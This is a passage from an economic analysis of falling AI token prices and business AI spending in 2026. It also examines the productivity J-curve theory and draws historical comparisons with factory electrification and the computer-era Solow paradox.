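Companies began controlling costs in late spring. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their token leaderboards in May and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some businesses made cheaper models the default for their staff. According to Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*, one firm that tracks AI spending advises clients to cap engineers' use of expensive models. Engineers who reach the cap switch to cheaper open-weight models.

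The average price that businesses paid also fell. The effective price of OpenAI and Anthropic tokens, which Ramp calculates from its customers' billing records, fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). Phillips reported in October that a similar index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% since late May, from $2.07 to just under $1 (*The AI boom has a new complication*, 2026).

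The October figures in Ramp (2026) show a further fall, though with some large swings on the way:

| Effective price per million tokens | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | $0.48 | $0.90 | $0.68 |
| Week ending 25 September | $0.80 | $0.73 | $0.76 |
| Week ending 23 October | $0.46 | $0.61 | $0.56 |

OpenAI's price rose by two thirds in September and then fell by more than 40%. Roytburg reports that earlier flagship launches caused similar spikes, which faded as customers went back to cheaper models. The rows may not be strictly comparable, because Ramp seems to revise the series. Phillips used the series in October and put its peak at $1.22 in late February.

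These prices come from customers of Ramp's token-tracking product, whose spending Ramp says is not representative of all AI spending on its platform. Ramp developed the product with more than 1,300 businesses that together use over 100 trillion tokens a month (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*). The sample is far bigger than OpenRouter's in total volume, but it leans towards technology companies.

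In August and September, token use kept rising while spending stayed flat. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips this had not happened before. In the week ending 23 October, businesses used 37.1% more tokens than four weeks earlier and spent 8.9% more. AI spending across all Ramp customers rose only 1.65% in October but reached a new peak, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

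Later data have weakened one widely reported sign of a slowdown. In September, Ramp reported that the heaviest-spending 1% of firms had cut their AI spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp's later index puts the August figure at $8,568 and September's at $9,568. Ramp had warned that the first figures could change as late transactions arrived, and it had already revised July's up. The flat spending of late summer may also be partly due to incomplete early data.

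### Why the average price fell

The average price a business pays for tokens can fall substantially without any seller changing its list prices. In April 2026, businesses paid an effective $1.00 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 40 cents for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Ramp's *AI token cost for businesses* (2026). A company that used only Opus and moved half its tokens to Haiku would cut its average price by 30%. Newer models can also cost less than old ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, cost businesses $2.31 per million tokens, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 cost $1.42.

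Ramp's customers moved towards mid-priced models. The share of tokens going to the most capable ones, such as Claude Opus, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from a peak of 53% in early August to 45% in early September, which was still higher than at the start of July. A month after its release, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent on them, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp concludes that Fable's price, twice Sol's, is about the most that businesses will currently pay. One month is a short test, especially as companies were then telling staff to avoid the expensive models.

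Caching also lowers the average price, which makes the elasticity look higher than it is. Suppose a company sends Astra a record of 100,000 tokens once, which costs 80 cents. It then gives the job to an agent (a program that works through a task in many steps), which reads the same record 20 times. At the rates in the first section, storing the record costs $1.00 and the other 19 readings cost 76 cents. The company now uses 20 times as many tokens at an average price of 88 cents per million instead of $8. Someone who saw only these totals would calculate an elasticity of about 1.4, although no price had changed.

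Companies are making this change. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that longer agent sessions lower average prices because much of their text comes from the cache. According to the *Times* article, Borri and colleagues found that caching had held spending down even as token use and the posted prices of frontier models rose. Token counts and average prices from 2026 therefore exaggerate the changes in companies' use of AI and in what they pay for it.

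List prices fell as well. OpenAI's July cut took 80% off the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic announced cuts in August.

Cheap Chinese open-weight models matter much more on OpenRouter than on Ramp. Aubakirova and colleagues found that these models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. According to Tunguz's *Model release exhaustion*, 84% of the platform's tokens in 2026 go to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these deliver about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

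On Ramp, only 6.4% of businesses that buy AI used platforms offering open-weight models in August, and DeepSeek accounted for 0.2% of token volume in late October. Ramp's effective price covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so switching to Chinese models cannot directly explain any of the fall in that price. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of customers at the two companies. Chinese models probably matter mostly because the threat of customers switching to them keeps American prices down.

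### Sellers' margins and pricing plans

Lower prices reduce sellers' margins only when costs do not fall too. A seller with a gross margin of 40% spends 60 cents of each dollar of sales on serving customers. If it cuts its prices by 27% and its costs stay the same, its margin drops to about 18%. But if its average price falls by 27% because customers use more cached tokens, its margin may hardly change, since those tokens cost much less to serve.

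In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (2026), the venture capitalist Tunguz reports that specialist cloud companies raised rents on AI chips by 48% in a year, but he thinks better software is lowering the cost of a token faster than rents are raising it. PitchBook is more pessimistic, and in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) it puts the lowest prices on the market below the cost of serving. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley sees risk in up to $300 billion of data-centre bonds if token prices fall.

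Sellers also respond by changing how they charge. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, works out the most profitable ways to charge customers whose needs the seller can't observe. The seller should offer a menu of plans and let customers choose among them. One plan is a prepaid budget, another lowers the price per token for customers who commit to a minimum spend, and a third combines a fixed fee with a charge per token. Heavy users then pay more in total but less per token. When a cheap open-weight rival appears, customers who value AI least switch to it and those who value it most stay, so the seller should cut prices for the customers in between. OpenAI's steep price cut for Luna in July seems to fit this, although the company gave other reasons.

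Customers can pay very different amounts for the same use, depending on whether they subscribe or pay by the token. Elisity, a cybersecurity company with a flat-rate plan for 150 users, told the *Times* that its spending would quadruple if it paid by the token. It would then have to reconsider how much it uses AI.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that the company would like to charge enterprise customers for completed work instead of tokens, according to Roytburg. This would shift the cost of failed attempts from the buyer to the seller and let the seller keep more of any fall in token costs. If a company pays $1 for each finished job and the cost of the tokens used drops from 40 cents to 3 cents, the buyer saves nothing until a competitor offers the job for less.

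### Commodity or growing market

Some analysts think tokens are becoming a commodity, like wheat or salt, where buyers see little difference between sellers and competition pushes prices down to costs. The flat spending in August and September, the drift towards mid-priced models and the speed at which customers switch sellers all support this view. Anthropic's share of token spending on Ramp rose from 51% to 61% in the four weeks to 23 October, while OpenAI's fell from 44% to 35%.

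Others think cheaper tokens will keep enlarging the market. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* listed commoditisation among the confident predictions that had turned out wrong, because token spending had grown 13-fold instead of levelling off. Tunguz found that from January 2025 to mid-November 2026, token use on Ramp grew 85-fold and spending 29-fold. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with existing customers spending about nine times as much as before. The rise in chip rents is probably the best evidence for a Jevons effect in the strict sense, because it suggests that demand for computing is growing faster than supply, even though each token needs less computing. But AI companies also rent chips to train models, so not all of that demand comes from people buying tokens.

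Tunguz also calculates an elasticity of 4.3 from Ramp's data, in which token use grew 11.1-fold while the price fell 43%. This calculation attributes all of the growth to lower prices. If the true elasticity were 1.1, the price cut would have less than doubled token use, and the remaining sixfold growth would have come from better models, new kinds of work and agents that reread their own records. Growth in spending is evidence that demand has been rising, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from lower prices.

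The two views are compatible if they apply to different parts of the market. Tunguz compares AI to computer processors, where older chips became cheap commodities while each new generation brought in more money. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) sees a similar split, in which a few firms pay for frontier models to work on hard problems and everyone else uses simpler ones. On the evidence so far, spending grew much faster than prices fell until early 2026. Since August, spending has grown slowly at best, and it's too early to tell whether that is a pause.

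In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) reports that Sundays' share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sundays' share of card purchases. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most AI work. If so, employees' time limits how many tokens a company can use, however cheap tokens become. The agents that employees start may still be doing longer jobs each time, which these figures would not show.

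According to Roytburg, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue, so their response to prices largely determines whether total spending rises or falls. The median firm that pays for AI spent $15.70 per employee in September, less than the price of one ChatGPT Business seat. At that rate, free tokens would save it less than $200 per employee a year, so token prices probably do not limit its use of AI.

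## The productivity J-curve as a theory

For the median firm, tokens are probably not the main cost of using AI. According to the productivity J-curve theory, the larger cost is complementary investment, the spending on reorganisation, training and data that a new technology needs before it pays off. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the theory between 2017 and 2021. The theory is at its core a precise claim about errors in national accounts, but people now also use the name for looser claims.

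### Why fast technology and slow growth can coexist

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) asked why productivity growth was so slow when AI was improving so quickly. US output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other OECD countries. Solow had made a similar observation in 1987, that computers were everywhere but their effect didn't appear in the productivity figures.

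In the published version of the essay, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) weighed four explanations for why productivity growth was slow despite advances in AI. The hopes for AI might be false, as they were for flying cars. Statisticians might be missing benefits such as free apps, although GDP also left out some benefits in earlier eras. A few firms might be taking most of the gains and wasting much of them competing with each other, since two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, ad targeting and automated trading, often benefit one firm at another's expense. Finally, the gains might be real but take time to appear.

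They favoured delay as the explanation. Firms have to install a lot of a new technology before it affects national totals, and they also have to make complementary investments, many of which nobody has invented yet. For example, companies that install large planning systems almost always spend several times more on redesigning processes and training staff than on the hardware and software. An earlier study that Brynjolfsson co-wrote found that the productivity benefits of computers to firms peaked about seven years after the investment.

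The essay also gives reasons to expect a payoff. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million American drivers do the work of 3.5 million, output per worker in the private sector would be about 1.7% higher, or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. Cutting call-centre staff by 60% with AI would add another 1%. A few uses of AI could therefore raise national productivity noticeably if firms manage the change, but the essay cites evidence that failure is the most common result of transformations on this scale.

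### How hidden investment distorts official productivity

The essay treated delay and mismeasurement as rival explanations. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) combined the two, arguing that the delay itself makes the statistics wrong. Reorganising a business creates intangible capital, which means lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes and trained staff. Statisticians count the work but mostly not the asset, as with the insurer's rebuilt claims department in the first section. The name came from the economist Larry Summers, who compared the pattern to the trade J-curve, in which a fall in a country's currency first worsens its trade balance and then improves it.

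Suppose a firm produces 100 a year with fixed staff and equipment. For two years it diverts 5% of these inputs from normal production to reorganising, and the resulting capital earns 15% a year. For simplicity, this capital never wears out.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 95.75 | 101.5 |
| Hidden investment | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Full output | 100 | 100 | 100.75 | 101.5 |
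| Measured inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of hidden capital | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Full inputs | 100 | 100 | 100.75 | 101.5 |
| Official TFP | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.958 | 1.015 |
| True TFP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The firm is equally efficient throughout, but its measured TFP changes. In year 1, the official figures count all the inputs but omit 5 of output, so TFP seems to fall 5%. In year 3, they count all the output but omit the hidden capital that helped produce it, so TFP seems 1.5% higher than at the start.

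The later rise in this example is only the return on what the firm spent. If investors require 15% a year, the reorganisation just breaks even. A real improvement in efficiency would come on top of this, so a rebound in official productivity would not by itself prove that AI had made firms more efficient. The firm gives up 9.25 of measured output in the first two years and gains 1.5 a year afterwards, so it doesn't recover the loss until year 9.

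The same reasoning gives a formula for a whole economy. Let Y be measured output, I hidden investment and s the share of measured output that goes to labour, and write gY, gI, gK and gL for the growth rates of output, hidden investment, capital and labour. The official calculation is the growth-accounting identity from the first section, rearranged:

official TFP growth = gY − (1 − s) × gK − s × gL

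A full account adds I to output. It also adds I to the income of capital, because total income must equal total output. If hidden capital grows at the same rate as measured capital, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume in their estimates, the full account becomes:

(1 + I/Y) × true TFP growth = gY + (I/Y) × gI − (1 − s + I/Y) × gK − s × gL

Subtracting the official line from the full one cancels most of the terms:

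(1 + I/Y) × true TFP growth − official TFP growth = (I/Y) × (gI − gK)

When hidden investment is a few per cent of output, 1 + I/Y is close to one, so the error in official TFP growth is roughly the ratio of hidden investment to output times the gap between the growth rates of hidden investment and capital. This is essentially the formula in the working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018).

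For example, suppose hidden investment is 2% of output and grows 30% a year, while capital grows 3%. Official TFP growth is then too low by about 0.54 percentage points (0.02 × 27). If true TFP is growing 0.4% a year, official TFP falls slightly. The 2017 essay warned that some statistics could have the wrong sign in this way. If hidden investment later levels off at 4% of output while capital still grows 3%, official growth is too high by 0.12 points.

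The direction of the error in measured productivity growth depends on how fast hidden investment is growing, and the amount of that investment matters only in combination with its growth. Official TFP therefore begins to recover in year 2 of the worked example, even though the firm is still diverting 5% of its inputs. Similarly, an economy can spend heavily on reorganisation every year with hardly any error in its measured productivity growth, as long as that spending grows no faster than the capital stock.

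### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred hidden investment from the stock market. If a firm's recorded assets were everything it owned and investors priced them correctly, its market value would equal the cost of replacing those assets. When investors pay more, the extra may be the value of assets that don't appear in the accounts.

The 2018 version tested this by regressing the market value of listed American firms on their total assets and their stock of past research and development (R&D), using about 665,000 observations going back to 1961. Investors valued a dollar of ordinary assets at almost exactly a dollar, but a dollar of R&D at between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on what else the regression controlled for. If $2 is typical, each dollar of R&D comes with about a dollar of hidden capital.

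Correcting for this barely changes the TFP figures, because R&D investment has been steady for decades and the growth gap in the formula is close to zero. Computers are different. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides on the joint work, gives the results for each type of capital:

| Capital | Market value per dollar | Adjusted TFP level compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
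| R&D | about $2, estimated | almost the same |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.7% higher in 2016 |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% higher in 2016 |

The 2021 article estimates that, after adjusting for hidden capital tied to hardware and software, TFP was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. That gap built up over almost 50 years, so official TFP growth was too low by an average of roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. The dip for hardware is over, and the hidden capital built around it has lately caused official figures to overstate growth. Syverson was less sure about software.

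The 15.9% depends heavily on the $10 figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no firm-level records of computer capital, so they couldn't repeat the R&D regression. They took the number from a 2002 study, which found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4 and so a 95% interval of about $4 to $20. The error in the formula is proportional to hidden investment, so the adjustment can be roughly rescaled, to about 5% at the bottom of that interval and 35% at the top. They also tried multipliers of $5, $3 and $2, and at $2 the same scaling gives an adjustment of less than 2%.

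The method also assumes that the extra market value reflects useful hidden assets. Investors may instead be paying for monopoly profits or overestimating a firm's prospects. Well-run companies may also buy more computers and be worth more for unrelated reasons, which would make the multiplier too high. The evidence supports the direction of the adjustment better than its size.

For AI, the estimates are rougher still. In the 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether hidden AI investment could explain why annual US GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07. That gap came to $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI the year before, so their hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount to explain the gap. They found that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent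 much less on AI.

This calculation is too generous, because it compares a level of investment with a shortfall in growth. To take 0.55 points off growth in a single year, hidden investment has to rise by $107 billion that year. Visible AI investment had grown 300% in three years, or about 59% a year. At that pace, hidden investment would have risen by about $40 billion to reach $107 billion, enough to explain a little over a third of the slowdown in 2017. The same problem limits what Syverson's later figures for Australia can explain. Hidden AI investment there might have been 0.4% of GDP in 2022, but at the forecast growth of 24% a year it would take only about 0.1 percentage point off measured growth.

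The multiplier is also hard to apply to AI because it attaches hidden capital to the computers a firm owns, and a firm that buys AI by the token doesn't own the computers that run it. Cloud companies and AI developers own them, while their customers do the reorganising. It would therefore be wrong to expect ten dollars of hidden capital for each dollar spent on a data centre.

### Three claims that share the name

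People use "J-curve" for at least three different claims about why gains from AI are missing.

| Claim | What happens early on | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting error | Official productivity dips, but output including hidden investment does not | Productivity is weak although firms spend little on reorganising, or that spending has stopped growing |
| Adjustment loss | Firms that adopt the technology really do perform worse for a while | Adopters never do worse than similar firms, or they do worse and never recover |
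| Slow diffusion | Productivity stays on its old path because few firms use the technology heavily | Most firms use it heavily for years and productivity still doesn't rise |

The 2021 article models the dip as an accounting error. If this is right, counting all the hours that firms spend on training and redesign as investment would make the dip disappear.

An adjustment loss would remain after that correction. For example, a firm that switches to a new system may lose customers for good because staff make mistakes and orders go out late. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes a similar claim about software development, placing AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve because companies have adopted the tools faster than they have learned to specify and check the work. It also cites Census Bureau data on factories, in which AI first disrupted production and then improved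 it at most firms.

In practice these two claims are hard to separate. The 2018 model counts the cost of adjusting as hidden investment, which makes sense if staff learn from their mistakes, but the loss is waste if they learn nothing. Measured output in year 1 is 95 in both cases, so only later results show whether the loss was an investment. Failures also lower the average payoff. If three out of five reorganisations in the worked example earned nothing and the others earned 15%, the average return would be 6%, and many firms would have done better not to start.

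Slow diffusion does not require a productivity dip. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) hold a version of the slow-diffusion view. They are very optimistic about AI's capabilities but expect it to affect GDP growth with long and variable lags. They think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation. Someone could accept this view and reject the accounting error entirely, because firms have little reason to build hidden capital around a technology that few of them use intensively.

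US productivity growth has recently picked up, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes predate generative AI. If there is an AI-related dip, faster growth from other sources is masking it. Slow diffusion fits this pattern without further assumptions, whereas the accounting-error explanation needs separate evidence that hidden investment is rising quickly.

### Where the price of AI enters

The model by Brynjolfsson and colleagues does not include token prices, so what follows is an inference from it, not one of their findings.

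Cheaper AI raises the return on reorganising, so some reorganisations that weren't worth doing at the old price become worthwhile. Suppose the worked example's 10 units of hidden capital let the firm earn an extra 2.5 a year before paying for tokens, and the tokens cost 1. The firm keeps 1.5, which is the 15% return. If token prices then fall 13-fold, the tokens cost about 0.08 and the return rises to about 24%.

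If the firm responds by diverting 10% of its inputs for two years instead of 5%, and earns 24% on all of the resulting capital, its measured output goes from 100 to 90, 92.4 and then 104.8. The dip is twice as deep, and the later gain is about three times as large. A big fall in the price of AI could therefore make official productivity look worse in the short run, because firms respond by diverting more of their inputs.

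A price cut also immediately saves money for firms that already use AI, which raises their measured productivity. The saving is tiny at the median firm, and many of the heaviest spenders have used more tokens as prices fell, so they may save little.

Two other responses would weaken the effect. Cheap AI could do part of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects a company's old systems. If that halved the staff time needed for the same reorganisation, it would halve the dip too. Firms might also wait because they expect next year's models to make this year's redesign obsolete. AI would then spread slowly despite rapidly falling prices, with no dip while firms waited. Price data can't show which of these responses is the most common, because that depends on how much time and money firms are putting into reorganisation.

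### Whether any evidence could refute it

The J-curve theory can look like an excuse for weak productivity, because a believer could fit any figures to it. Weak productivity can be explained as firms investing, and strong productivity as the investment paying off. A technology that never raised productivity would therefore look the same as one whose gains had not yet arrived.

Some recent uses of the theory are open to this complaint. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores companies on how much they could gain from AI, treats the J-curve as "the definitive answer" to where the returns are. On this account, the returns exist but are delayed. But delayed returns look the same as absent returns until the delay ends, so missing returns alone can't be evidence of a delay. The claim that AI-assisted programming is at the bottom of the curve has the same weakness, because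 a low point is the bottom only if a recovery follows.

The best reply is that the formula is more restrictive than these uses suggest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for hidden investment, the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 became larger, at least through 2018, so their method did not explain it away. Syverson points out that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it changes in the right direction and at the right time. The R&D result is similar, since a large amount of hidden capital explained almost none of the slowdown.

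The same test applies to AI. Hidden investment can explain missing gains today only if it is growing fast today, and that growth should show up in staff time, training budgets and consultants' fees. The median firm spends $15.70 per employee a month on AI. If it also made nine dollars of hidden investment for every dollar of AI, as the $10 multiplier implies for computers, the hidden investment would be about $141 per employee a month. At $60 an hour, that is a little over two hours of each person's time a month. A survey could show whether firms spend anything like that, and whether the amount is rising. If they spend much less, the accounting error is too small to explain much of the missing gains.

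Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the AI boom won't show up in the data until companies stop cutting costs and start building, and that investors have overlooked this opportunity. But if companies haven't started building, they haven't made much hidden investment either, so the failure to count that investment can't be what is holding the figures down.

Another reply is that weak growth now does little to predict later growth. The 2019 essay tested this by regressing average US productivity growth over ten years on growth over the previous ten. The coefficient for output per hour was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.18, and past growth explained less than 1% of the variation. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a bad decade as proof that AI has failed. But it does not support the theory, because a dip that reliably came before a boom would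 produce a negative coefficient. The test is also weak, since the data start in 1948 and cover only about seven separate decades.

The theory's formula doesn't specify how long the dip lasts. Under the essay's test, the hopes were false if productivity growth never recovers, which no one can establish by a given date. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* assumes that a company pays most of the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and gets the value between months 24 and 42, but it also says that lags for major technologies can last 20 to 30 years. The shorter schedule is testable now, because a company that began in early 2023 should have had its gains by mid-2026. The longer one can't be tested until the 2040s.

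The seven-year peak for computers lies between the two and comes from records of actual firms. If AI follows it, companies that began reorganising in 2024 should see their largest gains around 2031. If they had finished reorganising by then and were no more productive than similar firms that hadn't tried, the accounting error would no longer be a credible explanation.

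## How long electricity and computers took to pay off

Economists who expect a long wait for gains from AI usually cite the electric motor. American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until after 1919. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used that delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) Both histories suggest that firms gain most after they reorganise. They are a much weaker guide to how long AI will take, because estimates of the delay run from five years to a century, depending on what researchers measure.

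### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and how leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work then had to zigzag across the building.

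Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery a year later. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could now stop one group without stopping the others, and they typically used 20% to 25% less coal. Belts no longer had to pass through holes in the floors, through which fire could spread, so many firms also paid less for fire insurance.

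The last step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order of production, run cranes through the space the belts had filled, and rearrange one department without stopping the rest. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings with the work flowing from one end to the other.

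Unit drive usually cost more to install than group drive. It needed five to seven times the motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But in 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The saving on power was small by comparison, since fuel or purchased electricity was about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost. A superintendent at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

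### Why the surge came in the 1920s

Devine's figures, which draw on the economist John Kendrick's estimates, show how abruptly manufacturing changed after the First World War.

| US manufacturing | 1899–1909 | 1909–1919 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +58% | +41% | +64% |
| Hours worked | +39% | +25% | −5% |
| Capital | +86% | +71% | +8% |
| Electric share of drive capacity at end of decade | 25% | 53% | 78% |

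Electricity supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899. Until 1919, manufacturers added capital faster than output grew. In the 1920s, they raised output by 64% with fewer labor hours and hardly any more capital. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) estimate that manufacturing total factor productivity (TFP) grew more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

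Electric motors can't have started the slow decades, even though those decades look like the dip in a J-curve. Output per unit of capital had been falling since at least 1879, before any factory had an electric motor. The record fits slow diffusion better than the accounting error described in the previous section, although unmeasured investment may have made the later part of the slump look worse than it was.

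In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to TFP growth only after adoption passes 50%. Suppose each plant cuts its costs by 30% when it switches to the technology. National productivity growth then depends on how many plants switch each year. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, that number peaks when half have switched. Each switch also raises productivity by slightly more as average costs fall, so productivity growth peaks a little later, when about 54% of plants have switched.

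Electric motors passed 50% of drive capacity around 1919. But their share rose by 28 percentage points in the 1910s and by 25 in the 1920s, so by this rule alone, we would expect similar productivity gains in both decades. The larger change was probably in how factories used the motors. David found that the productivity surge was strongly associated with the spread of unit drive, in which motors drove individual tools. Nobody collected statistics on drive systems then, but Devine infers from technical journals and textbooks that unit drive became the most common system only after World War I. Machines also had to change. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

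Power also became much cheaper. David reports that its real price fell 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. By 1920 it was about a fifth of its 1892 level. Utilities used steam turbines and alternating current to build larger power stations and send electricity further. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919, and many small firms could use electricity for the first time.

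The direct saving was still small. If power made up 3% of a product's cost, an 80% fall in the price of power would lower the total cost by only 2.4%. Cheap power probably mattered more by making the new kind of factory practical for firms that could never have built their own power station.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories before the 1920s to old plants that still worked and that owners could not profitably replace. Suppose an old shaft-driven plant has running costs of $80 a unit, including $50 of wages, and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric plant would have running costs of $65 a unit, including $35 of wages, plus $20 a unit for construction. The owner keeps the old plant because $80 is less than $85. A newcomer, who would have to pay for construction either way, would choose the electric design.

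If wages rise by half, the old plant costs $105 a unit and the new one $102.50, so the owner has a reason to rebuild. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright link this rise to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the war interrupted and Congress then restricted. High investment in the 1920s also gave firms the chance to build new plants.

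The example assumes that the new plant works well from its first day. *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, by Atkeson and Kehoe, presents a model in which plants learn with experience and owners are reluctant to abandon what they know about the old technology. In the model, the new technology spreads slowly, and growth is delayed by about as much as it was historically. In the example, if inexperience added $5 a unit to the new plant's costs for the first few years, the owner might keep the old plant even after the wage rise. A firm that knew neither design would have to learn whichever one it chose, so inexperience would not be a reason to avoid the new one.

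*Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), a later paper by the same two economists, argues that a similar delay will recur with other technologies only if firms know a great deal about the old technology before the change begins. Most offices have decades of experience with their present software and procedures, so this condition may well hold for AI. A new company that builds its work around AI from the start would not have that experience.

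### Gains near cheap power

Some places gained earlier than the national figures suggest. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses manufacturing census records for large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Electricity was cheaper near hydroelectric stations, because sending it long distances was expensive or impossible. The paper therefore measures the gap in productivity growth between industries that used a lot of power and other industries, and compares that gap in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric station with the gap in counties further away. This removes the influence of anything that affected a whole industry or a whole county equally.

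By 1900, being near a power station had raised output per worker by about 4% more in industries with high power needs than in those with low needs. The difference grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without considering location, they found no clear gain until 1930, which matches the older account of a long delay.

They conclude that the main barrier was the high price or lack of electricity in many regions, and that the need to reorganise mattered less than historians had thought. Factories near hydropower changed their methods within about ten years. They used more capital per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers, and divided the work among more occupations. By 1895, about 10% of manufacturing patents already mentioned electricity.

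The date of 1900 is uncertain because most of the results rely on a 1912 map of power stations, some of which may not have existed in 1900. When Fiszbein and colleagues counted only counties that had a station in 1900, the results were much noisier and a gain appeared only by 1920. Their 1920 results also imply that 10% more electric horsepower per dollar of output went with about 15% higher output per worker, which is too much for the power alone to explain. The estimate probably includes the effect of reorganising, and perhaps some other advantage of these places. So the study is good evidence that gains came sooner where power was cheap, but it can't show that reorganising was easy elsewhere.

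*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses records of individual manufacturing plants in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Plants that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not, and average wages also rose. Owners chose when to electrify, so some of the difference may reflect better management or better prospects.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

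In 1987, Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. According to the figures David used, published in 1998, output per hour in American private business outside farming grew about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. TFP growth fell from about 2% a year in the first period to 0.1% in the last.

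Computers had been getting cheaper throughout, by roughly a third a year after adjusting for quality. But David cites the economist Daniel Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, which include software as well as hardware, fell only 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. Electricity prices fell at a similar rate, 7.0% a year, from 1899 to 1948.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that quality-adjusted computer prices had really fallen much faster, which would make electricity a poor analogy for computers. David replied that new software used up much of the extra processing power, so a faster processor did not make the user's work proportionately faster.

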